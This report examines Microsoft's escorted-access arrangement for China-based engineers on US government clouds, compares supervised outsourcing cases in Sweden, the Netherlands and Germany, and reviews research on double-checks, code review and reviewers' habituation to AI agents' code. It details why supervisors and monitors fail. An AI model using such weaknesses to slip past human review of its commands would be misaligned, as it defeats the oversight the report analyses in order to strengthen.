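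Dudley and Burke describe a related dispute over GCC High. A former FedRAMP reviewer told them that in 2020 two assessors, Coalfire and its replacement Kratos, privately admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to report privately concerns they were unwilling to raise with clients or include in official reports. FedRAMP later decided that Kratos should be pushing Microsoft harder and put the firm on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

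Kratos "absolutely refutes" the suggestion that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. It stands by its assessment of GCC High and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. The dispute was largely about how Microsoft encrypts data, so it isn't evidence that Kratos overlooked the escorts. But the dispute supports critics of the payment arrangement, since FedRAMP wouldn't need a private channel if assessors felt free to put everything in their reports. The General Services Administration disagrees, saying that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards and that assessors should report such problems as formal findings.

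FedRAMP authorised GCC High in December 2024, although its latest reviewers had managed to examine only two of the product's many services and lacked confidence in its overall security. The reviewers concluded that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product, and by then the government depended on it too heavily to reject it easily.

### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft argues that the engineer has no direct access, and that an attack would have to get past Lockbox and the automated code reviews as well as the escort. This argument does not require the escort to understand every command. Microsoft said it treats anyone with access to production systems as a possible risk "regardless of location or role". Even after it had stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon work, it told ProPublica that escorted sessions had been "tightly monitored and supplemented by layers of security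 mitigations."

Two of the people who developed the system also defended it. Pradeep Nair, the former Microsoft vice president, said that escorts completed role-specific training before touching a production system, and that the controls were strict enough to leave minimal risk. Erickson made a weaker claim, that the arrangement provides "a recording and a witness" and that engineers have limited reach. He also saw no extra threat from Microsoft employees in other countries.

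Erickson's version is stronger because limits on an engineer's access don't depend on what the escort understands. The anonymous escort's testimony also partly supports him, since the escort believed someone would "absolutely" catch a malicious update eventually. Nair's claim is harder to assess because he gave no figures or test results.

But a recording deters only people who have something to fear from it. An engineer in China working for her country's security services would have little to fear from American investigators, and might have more to fear from refusing the security services. So the deterrent was probably weakest against the adversary that worried the Pentagon most. An escort who didn't understand a command was also a limited witness, because he could confirm that he entered it but couldn't say much about its purpose.

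Erickson is right that an engineer's nationality is no evidence of bad intentions, but Daum was concerned about what a government could pressure an honest person to do. That threat was already known when Microsoft developed escorting. Around that time, a cyberattack that investigators linked to the Chinese state exposed the personal information of more than 22 million people, most of whom had applied for US security clearances.

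### Two hacks with no known link to escorts

No public evidence shows that anyone stole data or sabotaged a system through an escorted session. Some former officials have speculated beyond the evidence. Coker wondered whether escorting "could be part of an explanation" for past cyberattacks, but he named no specific attack. Mihelcic described the engineer in such a session as "probably in the Chinese intelligence service", but nobody has publicly identified any of Microsoft's engineers as a spy.

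The Insight Global escort worried most about a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers broke into the cloud mailboxes of senior US officials and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the attack, blamed security lapses at Microsoft. Its published report did not mention escorts, and Sherman and Coker, who both served on the board, told ProPublica that they couldn't recall the board ever discussing them. The board seems never to have considered whether escorts played a part.

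The other case concerns SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing and collaboration software. In July 2025, Microsoft announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had exploited flaws in SharePoint to break into hundreds of companies and government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security and the National Nuclear Security Administration. ProPublica then reported that a team in China had maintained SharePoint for years. ProPublica had seen screenshots of Microsoft's internal work-tracking system that showed employees in China fixing bugs in the version the hackers attacked.

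ProPublica found it unclear whether the team had any role in the attack. The connection looks suspicious, but hackers often find flaws in popular software without inside help. Microsoft dated the first attacks to 7 July or earlier and released a patch on 8 July, which the hackers bypassed. Either a leak from inside the company or an inadequate patch could explain the bypass, and nothing in ProPublica's report makes a leak the likelier explanation.

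The affected version of SharePoint runs on customers' own servers, so the team maintaining it was not sending commands through an escort to a live government cloud. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised the team and that managers reviewed its code. If the team did introduce or reveal a flaw, that would be a failure of code review and internal security. It would show that foreign maintenance can be risky, but not that an escort had let an attack through.

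### The Pentagon's unpublished findings

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud work three days after ProPublica's first story. Hegseth ordered a review of technology companies' use of foreign staff. In August 2025, his office told ProPublica that the review was complete and had identified several actions the department could take, but wouldn't describe them.

Later that month, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" documenting a "breach of trust". The department did not publish the letter or give ProPublica a copy. A letter of concern is a less serious warning than a "cure notice", which can lead the government to terminate a contract if the company doesn't fix the problem. Hegseth acknowledged that the programme "was designed to comply with contracting rules", but said it had exposed the department to unacceptable risk.

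He announced two further inquiries. An outside auditor would, at no cost to taxpayers, examine the escort programme, including code and other material that Chinese nationals had submitted. Pentagon experts would investigate whether Microsoft's employees in China had harmed the Pentagon's systems, including whether "they put anything in the code that we didn't know about."

The public still has no answer to that question. The investigation was under way in September 2025. In December the Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment on the status of either inquiry, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025). By July 2026, it was telling ProPublica that it couldn't comment on whether the investigation had found anything. Congress may know more, because a new law required the Pentagon to brief the defence committees,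 with updates on security incidents, by 1 June 2026 and then annually for three years.

The Pentagon's silence is weak evidence of whether investigators found a compromise, because silence is likely in either case. If they had found one, the department would have good reason to keep it secret, since China would learn what the United States had discovered and the agency that had accepted Microsoft's plan would be embarrassed. If they had found nothing, the department might still refuse to comment, especially if the records were too poor to rule out an attack.

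The lack of any publicly known attack in nearly a decade is somewhat better evidence. Insight Global had hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China, and even 200 a month would total 12,000 over five years. The lack of a known attack among so many interactions fits Erickson's view that the engineers were ordinary employees doing their jobs. It is less reassuring about rare exceptions, because a spy might need only one good opportunity.

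The chance of noticing an attack also depends on its type. Sabotage that shut down a Pentagon system would have been hard to miss, though officials might have mistaken it for an accident or kept it secret. A backdoor could sit unused for years, and an engineer who wrote down what she saw on a shared screen would leave no trace on the server.

Escorts who couldn't recognise malicious commands couldn't report them, and the logs may not compensate for this because they attribute the engineer's commands to the escort. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon did not require logs to identify both the escort and the engineer alongside the commands until September 2025. To identify who wrote a suspicious command in 2018, an investigator may have to rely on old tickets and Teams messages, if Microsoft still has them.

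## What happened where other outside technicians were supervised?

Organisations other than Microsoft have also let less-trusted technicians work on sensitive systems under supervision. A Swedish government agency did so with IBM, and a Dutch phone company did so with Huawei. A man in Maryland secretly lent his identity to a developer in China. In Germany, Microsoft itself was the less-trusted party, because a local company controlled its access to customers' data. Microsoft has since announced a related service for all of Europe. The supervisors differed in which of the escort's four jobs they did: holding the credentials, screening commands, keeping a record and stopping the work.

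| Case | Less-trusted party | Supervisor | Jobs done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish Transport Agency, 2015–2017 | IBM's unvetted technicians, many of them abroad | The agency | Very little after August 2015 | Outsiders could reach secret data for about two years |
| Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, 2021–2024 | A developer in China | Nobody, because employers thought Vong did the work | Vong supplied the credentials | The developer reached sensitive government systems |
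| KPN, around 2010 | Huawei's technicians | KPN | Disputed, with gaps in the record | Consultants found that Huawei could eavesdrop, but nobody has shown that it did |
| Microsoft's German cloud, announced 2015 | Microsoft | T-Systems, a German company | Controlled access, watched, could refuse | Microsoft replaced it with a cloud it runs itself |
| Data Guardian, announced 2025 | Microsoft's engineers outside Europe | Microsoft's staff in Europe | Would approve, watch and record access | Microsoft has listed it as "Coming soon" |

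### Sweden's four waivers

The Swedish Transport Agency is responsible for the country's registers of vehicles and driving licences. Until 2015, another public body, the Swedish Transport Administration, ran its computer systems. In April 2015 the agency signed a contract with IBM's Swedish subsidiary, which planned to use subcontractors abroad for much of the work. The government later asked Thomas Bull, a senior judge, to find out what had gone wrong. The resulting review of how the agency bought the service, *Granskning av Transportstyrelsens upphandling av it-drift* (Bull, Kristiansson and colleagues, 2018), is based on interviews and internal documents.

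Swedish law required the agency to vet people before they worked with information that affected national security. Normally it would have signed a security agreement with each supplier, then interviewed, checked and trained the supplier's staff, and only then given them access. But the handover began in May and IBM was due to take over on 1 September, with the summer holidays in between. Only the agency's head of protective security could handle the agreements.

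On 20 May, the director-general, Maria Ågren, signed a waiver that let IBM start learning the systems without all the agreements or the vetting. She approved three more by September. The second let unvetted technicians have accounts on the systems, and she agreed to it by telephone while on holiday. Nearly four weeks before she signed the third, the IT director told the project to treat it as signed. Several security staff told the inquiry that the first waiver was meant to show Ågren why she couldn't skip the checks, and that they were surprised when she signed it. Others involved contradicted this. Ågren said she had understood the waivers to be permissible, temporary exemptions.

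The Transport Administration, which was still running the systems, objected to having unvetted IBM employees on its premises. According to agency staff, the solution was to put them in a conference room, where for a while they could only watch the work on a screen. This prevented them from operating the systems but didn't hide secret information that appeared on the screen. The arrangement couldn't last because IBM was there to take over the work, and by August its technicians needed accounts with administrator rights.

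The agency's procedure for screening these requests required its security staff to confirm that each technician had signed a confidentiality agreement, and then to approve the account together with the head of operations. In August they received 15 requests for people who had not been through a register check (a search of police records) and whose employer had not signed a security agreement. The IT security specialists objected, but on 14 August one of them wrote that the requests had gone to the head of operations anyway, on the project owner's instructions. The project had also asked to remove IT security from the approval of later requests, because these could not meet the requirements.

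The manager who authorised the accounts at the time told the inquiry that the waivers made this possible and that there was no alternative. The written procedure still required a security sign-off, but Bull and colleagues could not establish who, if anyone, was giving it.

According to that manager, about 30 people from IBM and its subcontractors received administrator rights without vetting. Other agency staff put the original number of unvetted foreign technicians at about 70, which seems to include people with lesser rights. IBM's staff got the same broad rights that the Transport Administration had used, which in practice opened the agency's whole IT environment to them, except for the mainframe and the production of driving licences, where only vetted Swedish staff had access. The agency had not narrowed these rights to fit particular jobs, so it could not limit what the technicians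 did. It also had no monitoring, so it could not reliably reconstruct their actions afterwards.

Some of the technicians worked for a Serbian subcontractor and began receiving accounts in September 2015, but the agency didn't approve the company until February 2016. In October 2015, IBM told the project that all its subcontractors had signed a security agreement, and nobody on the project questioned this. The Serbian company still hadn't signed one in May 2016.

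Signatures were only a small part of the protection. The Security Police, Sweden's domestic security service, told the inquiry that a register check makes up about 10 per cent of vetting, and that the other 90 per cent is the organisation's own work, such as interviewing and training people. In the summer of 2015, the agency concentrated on the agreements and the register checks.

In October, the agency and IBM loosened the security agreement itself. A technician could now start work as soon as his vetting began, or in urgent cases without any vetting. Bull and colleagues concluded that this broke the Security Protection Act but changed little in practice, because unvetted technicians already had accounts.

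### Why the agency could not stop

The head of protective security reported the first waivers to the Security Police in June 2015. He also warned Ågren in writing that the armed forces and the police might no longer be able to use the protected cover identities that Swedish law provides. The Security Police opened a formal inspection on 25 September. On 25 November they advised the agency to prevent unauthorised people from accessing secret information, for example by stopping all or part of the outsourcing.

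IBM had taken over on 1 November. Ågren and her colleagues decided against halting the outsourcing because they thought it would shut down the agency's systems for a long time. The Transport Administration was still providing full backup that month, but planned to wind it down from December. An escort is in a similar position when he considers ending a session, because the fault will still be there and he can't repair it himself. The agency's problem was larger, since without IBM it would soon have had nobody to run its systems.

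Bull and colleagues criticised the Security Police for taking three months to open the inspection, for wording their advice as a recommendation, and for not checking whether anyone had followed it. Ågren said she did not understand how serious the situation was until she met the Security Police in February 2016. Her agency took back two systems the next month, and IBM cut off uncleared foreign technicians' direct access to them.

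At the same meeting, the Security Police said that they could not run register checks on foreign staff. The waivers had let people work while they waited for clearance, but the foreign technicians could never get this part of it. Until late that summer, the agency still planned as though they could pass. Its head of protective security then told the project that they could not. IBM warned that it could no longer guarantee the service, because technicians with accounts were leaving and it couldn't replace them with other foreign staff.

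The agency considered dismissing IBM but thought a new supplier or an in-house team would take two or three years to solve the problem, so it renegotiated. Under the new contract, signed in June 2017, only vetted Swedish staff could do the work. Agency staff said no foreign technicians remained after 1 October 2017.

The negotiations also give a rough idea of what cleared staff cost. In March 2017, IBM's proposed price for the remaining 43 months was about 260 million kronor, and the part for operating services had risen 27 per cent. No such figure is public for the US citizens whom Microsoft considered too expensive. The 27 per cent increase is substantial, but it doesn't look prohibitive for a system that holds military secrets. But it is a poor guide to Microsoft's costs, because the Swedish agency thought the price included items unrelated to security and was bargaining with a supplier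 it couldn't easily leave.

Even then, the agency could not say which of its data needed protection, so the new contract treated all of it as sensitive. Bull and colleagues thought this was expensive and unsustainable. They traced much of the affair to the agency not knowing what information it held. An owner that doesn't know this can't tell even a capable supervisor what to keep from the technicians.

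Ågren lost her post in January 2017 and later accepted a criminal penalty for carelessness with secret information. The Swedish Transport Agency acknowledged in its *Statement about the information in media regarding our IT public procurement* that IBM's technicians had worked on its systems without background checks. The government then changed the rules for other agencies. According to Computer Weekly's *Sweden puts government IT outsourcing under increased scrutiny*, agencies planning certain kinds of outsourcing must now consult the security authorities before inviting bids, and those authorities can stop a plan they consider unsafe. The decision is therefore made while the agency can still do without the supplier.

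### The man who lent his identity

Vetting a worker doesn't help if someone else does the work. *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, describes how Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong was hired on a government contract and let a developer in China do the job.

In January 2023, a man living in Shenyang, whom prosecutors call John Doe, applied in Vong's name to a technology company in Virginia for a job open only to US citizens. The application falsely said that Vong had a university degree and 16 years of experience as a software developer. In March, Vong attended an online interview with the company's chief executive and showed his driving licence and US passport. The company hired him and assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The software he was supposed to work on helps government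 agencies manage sensitive information about national defence.

The FAA authorised Vong to receive an identity card for government buildings and systems, and the company gave him a laptop. Vong installed remote access software that let Doe use the laptop from China while hiding his location. Doe did the development work with Vong's credentials until July. The company paid more than $28,000 in wages, and Vong sent part of the money overseas.

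Vong did this to at least 13 American companies between 2021 and 2024. They paid him more than $970,000 for work done by Doe or other people overseas. Several of the companies supplied his services to other government agencies, which unknowingly gave the developers access to sensitive systems. Prosecutors said Doe's messages suggest that he is a North Korean who was earning money for his government. A judge sentenced Vong to 15 months in prison.

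This was a fraud, and none of the employers had agreed to anything like escorted access. But Vong did the one job an untrained escort can certainly do, which is to hold a credential that the less-trusted party cannot get. The identity check worked as intended because Vong was who he said he was, but Doe did the development work. Vong couldn't have screened that work because he had no experience of software development. Anyone who looked up who had used the account would have found Vong's name.

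An honest escort is considerably better than this. He knows the engineer exists, doesn't hide her location from his employer, and can end the session. But his advantage is much smaller in judging the commands if he doesn't understand them.

Better control of the laptop would probably have helped more than another identity check. Software restrictions like those on Microsoft engineers' workstations might have stopped Vong from installing the remote access program. A detailed technical interview might also have exposed him, unless Doe was giving him the answers.

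### KPN's missing records

KPN is one of the largest phone companies in the Netherlands. In 2009, it was preparing to hand over management of the Chinese equipment in its mobile network to the manufacturer, Huawei, and asked the consultancy Capgemini to assess the risks. Capgemini delivered a confidential report in 2010, which the newspaper de Volkskrant revealed in April 2021.

According to the passage quoted by Computer Weekly, Capgemini found that Huawei's staff could eavesdrop on KPN's mobile numbers, both from KPN's buildings and from China. Capgemini wrote that Huawei "gains unauthorised access to the heart of the mobile network from China." The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Huawei was able to monitor all calls* notes that Huawei also knew which numbers the Dutch police and intelligence services had under surveillance. A technician with that knowledge could warn a suspect without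 changing anything on the network, so a supervisor who checked only the technician's commands would not have detected the warning.

Capgemini described what Huawei could do, not what it did. The Irish Times' *Huawei could have eavesdropped on Dutch mobile network's calls, report says* likewise reports only that Huawei "could have been monitoring" calls. Huawei denied having had unauthorised access or taken any data. KPN told reporters that it had found no evidence of eavesdropping and, according to City A.M.'s *Huawei and Dutch telecoms firm hit back over spying report*, that no supplier had "unauthorised, uncontrolled or unlimited" access to its systems.

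KPN's denial would be more convincing if it had kept better records. The Conversation's *Huawei's ability to eavesdrop on Dutch mobile users is a wake-up call* reported that KPN lacked the records to establish how often Huawei's staff had accessed the sensitive parts of its network. If so, KPN may well have found no evidence, but it had little chance of finding any. Capgemini's full report remains unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how large the gaps were or whether KPN later closed them.

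KPN also described a safer arrangement. Total Telecom's *Was Huawei listening in on KPN's mobile network* reported that, according to KPN, its own employees had carried out the 2010 network upgrades with support from Huawei's staff. This resembles view-only advice and depends on having engineers who understand the equipment, which KPN said it had. KPN also said it had decided not to outsource the maintenance of its core network because of Capgemini's report.

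The next day, de Volkskrant reported that KPN was still outsourcing the management of its 4G network to Huawei. The two accounts may concern different parts of the network. But if the newspaper was right, KPN's own engineers were in charge of less than the company's reply suggested.

The savings may have made Huawei hard to turn down. When Telfort, a KPN subsidiary, needed a new customer and billing system, Huawei asked for a quarter of its competitors' price, according to confidential documents seen by de Volkskrant. An owner that saves this much sets aside less money for people who could check the supplier's work, and it has more to lose by sending the supplier away.

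### A trustee for Microsoft's cloud

The German arrangement gave the supervisor more independence. Deutsche Telekom (2015) announced in November that its subsidiary T-Systems would become the "data trustee" for a new Microsoft cloud offering Azure, Office 365 and Dynamics CRM Online from two German data centres. According to Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany*, access to customers' data required permission from either the customer or T-Systems. E-Commerce Times' *Microsoft Hands Cloud Data Control to German Trustee* reported that if T-Systems gave permission, Microsoft could reach the data only under T-Systems' supervision.

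T-Systems therefore controlled access, supervised it and could refuse it. Its staff also worked for a different company from the engineers they supervised. Microsoft's digital escorts, many of whom worked for Microsoft's own contractors, had much less independence. T-Systems had a commercial reason to be strict, because customers were choosing this cloud partly because T-Systems controlled access to it. But it wasn't completely independent, because Deutsche Telekom also had a reason to keep Microsoft happy. Deutsche Telekom called the expanded partnership with Microsoft a vital step in growing its own cloud business.

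The trustee's stated role was to protect customer data, so, as with Customer Lockbox, its supervision may not have covered a firewall change that didn't involve customer data. T-Systems is an IT company, so it presumably had people who could follow much of what Microsoft's engineers did. But those engineers specialized in Microsoft's own software, so some skill gap would have remained.

Microsoft dropped the model about three years later. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is discontinuing the German data trustee model* quotes Microsoft's explanation that customers' needs had shifted and that the cloud's isolation limited "the flexibility and consistency customers desire today." Microsoft replaced the model with new data centre regions in Berlin and Frankfurt that it manages directly.

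This explanation is plausible, though it may be incomplete, because Microsoft had its own reasons to prefer a cloud without a trustee controlling access. Keeping one country's cloud separate makes it harder to offer the same services there as everywhere else. The explanation doesn't point to a security failure. The trustee may have protected data well, but the arrangement may have been less convenient than customers were willing to accept.

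Microsoft returned to supervised access in June 2025, when *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* introduced Data Guardian. In this European service, local staff are to supervise engineers elsewhere. An undated Microsoft product page lists the service as "Coming soon", so there are no results yet.

Data Guardian would be broader than the German trustee in one respect, because it applies to all remote access by Microsoft's engineers to the systems that store and process European customers' data, not only to access to the data itself. A firewall change should therefore need approval too. According to a Microsoft brochure, this covers Azure, Microsoft 365 and all the company's other commercial cloud services, so someone could have to watch a very large number of sessions.

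But the supervisors will be Microsoft employees. If one of them delays an urgent repair, the complaint will go to managers at the same company. Microsoft describes them by where they live, which doesn't affect whether they can recognise a harmful command. The tamper-evident ledger is probably the strongest part of the design, and something like it would have helped KPN.

### What happened after a refusal

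In Sweden, the agency's IT security specialists and the Transport Administration both objected to the same unvetted technicians, and both were right about the rules. IBM's people ended up in a conference room after the Transport Administration objected, but the project responded to the specialists' objections by no longer asking them to sign off. The Transport Administration was still running the systems, so IBM needed its cooperation to get in, although that influence would not last because its contract was about to end. The specialists could only refuse to sign a form, which the project owner could send to someone else.

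An owner could check whether supervision has any effect by asking what happened the last time a supervisor refused something. If the work went ahead unchanged, the approval step is only a formality. A lack of refusals doesn't settle the question, because the technicians may have behaved well.

To refuse access, an owner also needs someone else who can do the work. The Swedish agency kept unvetted people away from its mainframe and licence production, even while it was waiving the rules elsewhere, and vetted Swedish staff did that work. KPN said that it kept its core maintenance in-house, which required its own engineers. Owners who had nobody else to do the job usually put the deadline ahead of the rules.

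None of these cases offers a public example of a supervisor who read a harmful command and stopped it, perhaps partly because such successes rarely make the news. But where supervision succeeded, it did so by keeping outsiders away from the system or by having the owner's own staff do the work. A human relay can't rely on either method, because its purpose is to pass an outsider's commands into the system.

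## How well do people catch faults in work they did not write?

To stop a harmful command in a relay, the escort has to recognise it by reading it. No public test shows how often Microsoft's escorts could do this, but researchers have studied similar work by nurses, who check each other's drug doses, and programmers, who review each other's code. Both groups miss many faults, even though they usually know the work about as well as the person they are checking, while an escort usually knows it less well.

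### Independent and primed checks

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it, especially if a wrong dose would be dangerous. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose herself and compares her answer with what her colleague has prepared. In a primed check, her colleague first tells her the expected answer, perhaps by saying "that's two millilitres, isn't it?", and she confirms it. Priming weakens the check because people tend to find the answer they expect, and a nurse who starts from her colleague's calculation can repeat any mistake in it.

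In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and its written policy explained each step. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of the 3,563, or 1 per cent. They did a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for 92.5 per cent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

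The required checks made no measurable difference. Doses with a double-check had 72 errors per 100, and doses without one had 71. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so not all of these errors were dangerous. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. We can learn little from this result about independent checks, because the nurses did so few of them.

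The second check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses requested it 416 times. The checked doses did have fewer errors than the unchecked ones, 29 per 100 compared with 37. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, so nurses may have asked when they were unsure and then paid attention to the answer. Alternatively, nurses who ask for a check may be more careful anyway. If the first explanation is right, a check works better when somebody has a doubt than when a rule requires it every time. That would be a weakness of a relay, where the escort has to check every command.

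Other studies of double-checking are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were scarce but argued, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively.

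The more favourable results are modest. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older trial that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. In a simulation with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses, 7 of the 21 pairs who double-checked caught a planted error, compared with 2 of the 22 who did not. A second person therefore probably helps somewhat, but two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the error.

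People miss faults partly because they skip much of the check. In the simulated hospital room of *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check. Only 55 per cent noticed that a drug was the wrong strength or form, and 60 per cent noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. It also warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the check was independent. Similarly, a log entry showing that an escort entered a command doesn't show that he read it properly.

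The engineer primes the escort by explaining what she is about to do before she sends the command. To check her work independently, he would have to work out which commands the job needs before seeing hers, and if he could do that, he would have little need for her. He could still make parts of the check independent, for instance by looking up which server the job concerns before she tells him.

### The Citibank payment

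In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay lenders to the cosmetics firm Revlon about $7.8 million in interest, but it sent them almost $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money. Citibank required three people to approve a transfer like this, and all three approved it.

After a trial in New York, Judge Jesse Furman set out what had happened. Citibank's software, Flexcube, had no easy way to make the payment the bank wanted. The staff instead entered it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and tried to keep the principal (the sum Revlon had borrowed) from leaving the bank by diverting it to an internal account. To do this they had to enter the internal account's number in three fields, but they filled in only the one labelled "principal".

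A contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. They all believed that the one field was enough, but according to Flexcube's manual, all three fields were necessary. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. Some money was supposed to leave, so the warning would have been true of the intended payment too. Staff discovered the mistake the next day, after the money had gone.

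Three checks are much safer than one when the reviewers' misses are unrelated. If each reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of missing a mistake, all three will miss it only once in a thousand times. At Citibank the misses were closely related, because the three people shared a wrong belief about how the software worked. Even if the second and third had looked at the screen on their own, they would have seen what they expected to see. An independent check needs a separate source of knowledge as well as a separate look. An escort lacks that separate source if he learned the system from the engineers he supervises, or if he asks an AI agent to explain its own command.

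Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. According to Law360's *2nd circ gives citi win in 500m revlon wire transfer fight* (2022), Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the lenders should have suspected a mistake because the loan wasn't due and the repayment was unexpected. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records that Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders by that December.

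Leval's point also applies outside the law. Three people who used Flexcube for their work could not see that the settings were wrong, but someone who had never used it could have seen that the amount was. Similarly, an escort with little technical knowledge would do better with a plain statement of what a command will change than with the command itself, as long as the statement doesn't come from whoever wrote the command.

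### Programmers looking for security flaws

Code review is closer to the escort's job. Before a change to a program goes live, another programmer reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) had 146 people, most of them working in software, review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers had planted one security flaw in the code and did not mention security beforehand.

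Eighty participants got a program that inserted a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could type in their own instructions. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the best known in software, and 52 of the 80 (65 per cent) found it. The other 66 participants got a program that accepted a number without checking its range, which let a user gain something by entering a negative number. Only 14 of them (21 per cent) found that flaw. The two flaws have the same underlying cause and similar fixes, and differ mainly in that programmers have seen SQL injection in textbooks.

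Braz and her colleagues then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the number flaw. The remaining 60 still couldn't find the vulnerability, even though the code was short.

Many of the participants said they had been looking for ordinary bugs or untidy code. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, which tested whether instructions would help. The 150 participants were given code with two flaws. It wrote sensitive information into an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

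| What the reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the sensitive error message | Found the outdated password method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| An instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The instruction and a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The instruction and a checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

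The instruction made a very large difference and took almost no effort to give. The checklists had no measurable benefit, not even the one the researchers had written around the flaws in the code. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and some participants said a checklist item had prompted them to go back to a line they had skipped.

The instruction worked because many of these reviewers had the knowledge but weren't using it. It did less for people who lacked the knowledge. Those who missed the password flaw most often said they didn't know enough, and one participant had noticed MD5 and judged it a good choice. Likewise, telling an escort to watch for malicious commands is sensible, but it can't help him recognise a dangerous command he has never seen. The Insight Global escort was well aware of the risk but couldn't tell whether commands were malicious.

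A reviewer who received no security instruction gave another reason for missing the password flaw: "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Nursing researchers similarly worry that when two nurses share a check, neither feels responsible for it. Microsoft's other safeguards, such as Lockbox, may also have given an escort reason to think that someone else would catch what he missed.

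### Code written by AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It can lead people to accept a wrong answer from the machine, or to fail to look for a problem because the machine hasn't flagged one. A person escorting an AI agent would be at risk of making both errors.

Programmers say they are warier of AI-written code than of code written by people. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries who had reviewed both kinds. About 65 per cent said they initially trusted AI-written changes less. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 per cent for a human-written one. These are self-reports, and people who have just compared the two kinds of code side by side may describe themselves as more careful than they are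 when busy.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the work of an invented AI tool. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled parts, up to 60 per cent longer where the code was more complex. The size of the jumps their eyes made, which indicates how closely somebody is reading, didn't change. The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped them find more.

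In a larger experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code correction. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI author. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made developers more likely to accept a wrong correction. Warning an escort that an AI wrote the commands may therefore do little to help them catch faults, and keeping the commands simple might help more.

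The clearest signs of automation bias come from people who use AI for their own work. Rahman and colleagues also describe a security experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues which found that developers trusted AI-written code too much and did not review it carefully. These findings don't necessarily contradict the survey, because reviewing a stranger's code differs from using a tool that helps you finish your own job. An escort is in both situations, since he is supposed to check the AI agent and also needs it to repair the server.

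*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Reviewers may have examined the AI-written code more closely, or it may have had more problems to discuss.

### When faults are rare

People also get worse at spotting something the longer they wait for it. Psychologists call this the vigilance problem. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals later in their watches. A long run of harmless commands could have a similar effect on an escort, even one who knows exactly what a harmful command looks like.

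The best recent evidence on AI-written work is indirect. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews made over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the changes in the tenth of reviews where they had the least experience with AI agents' code, and 42.4 per cent in the tenth where they had the most. Over the same range, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

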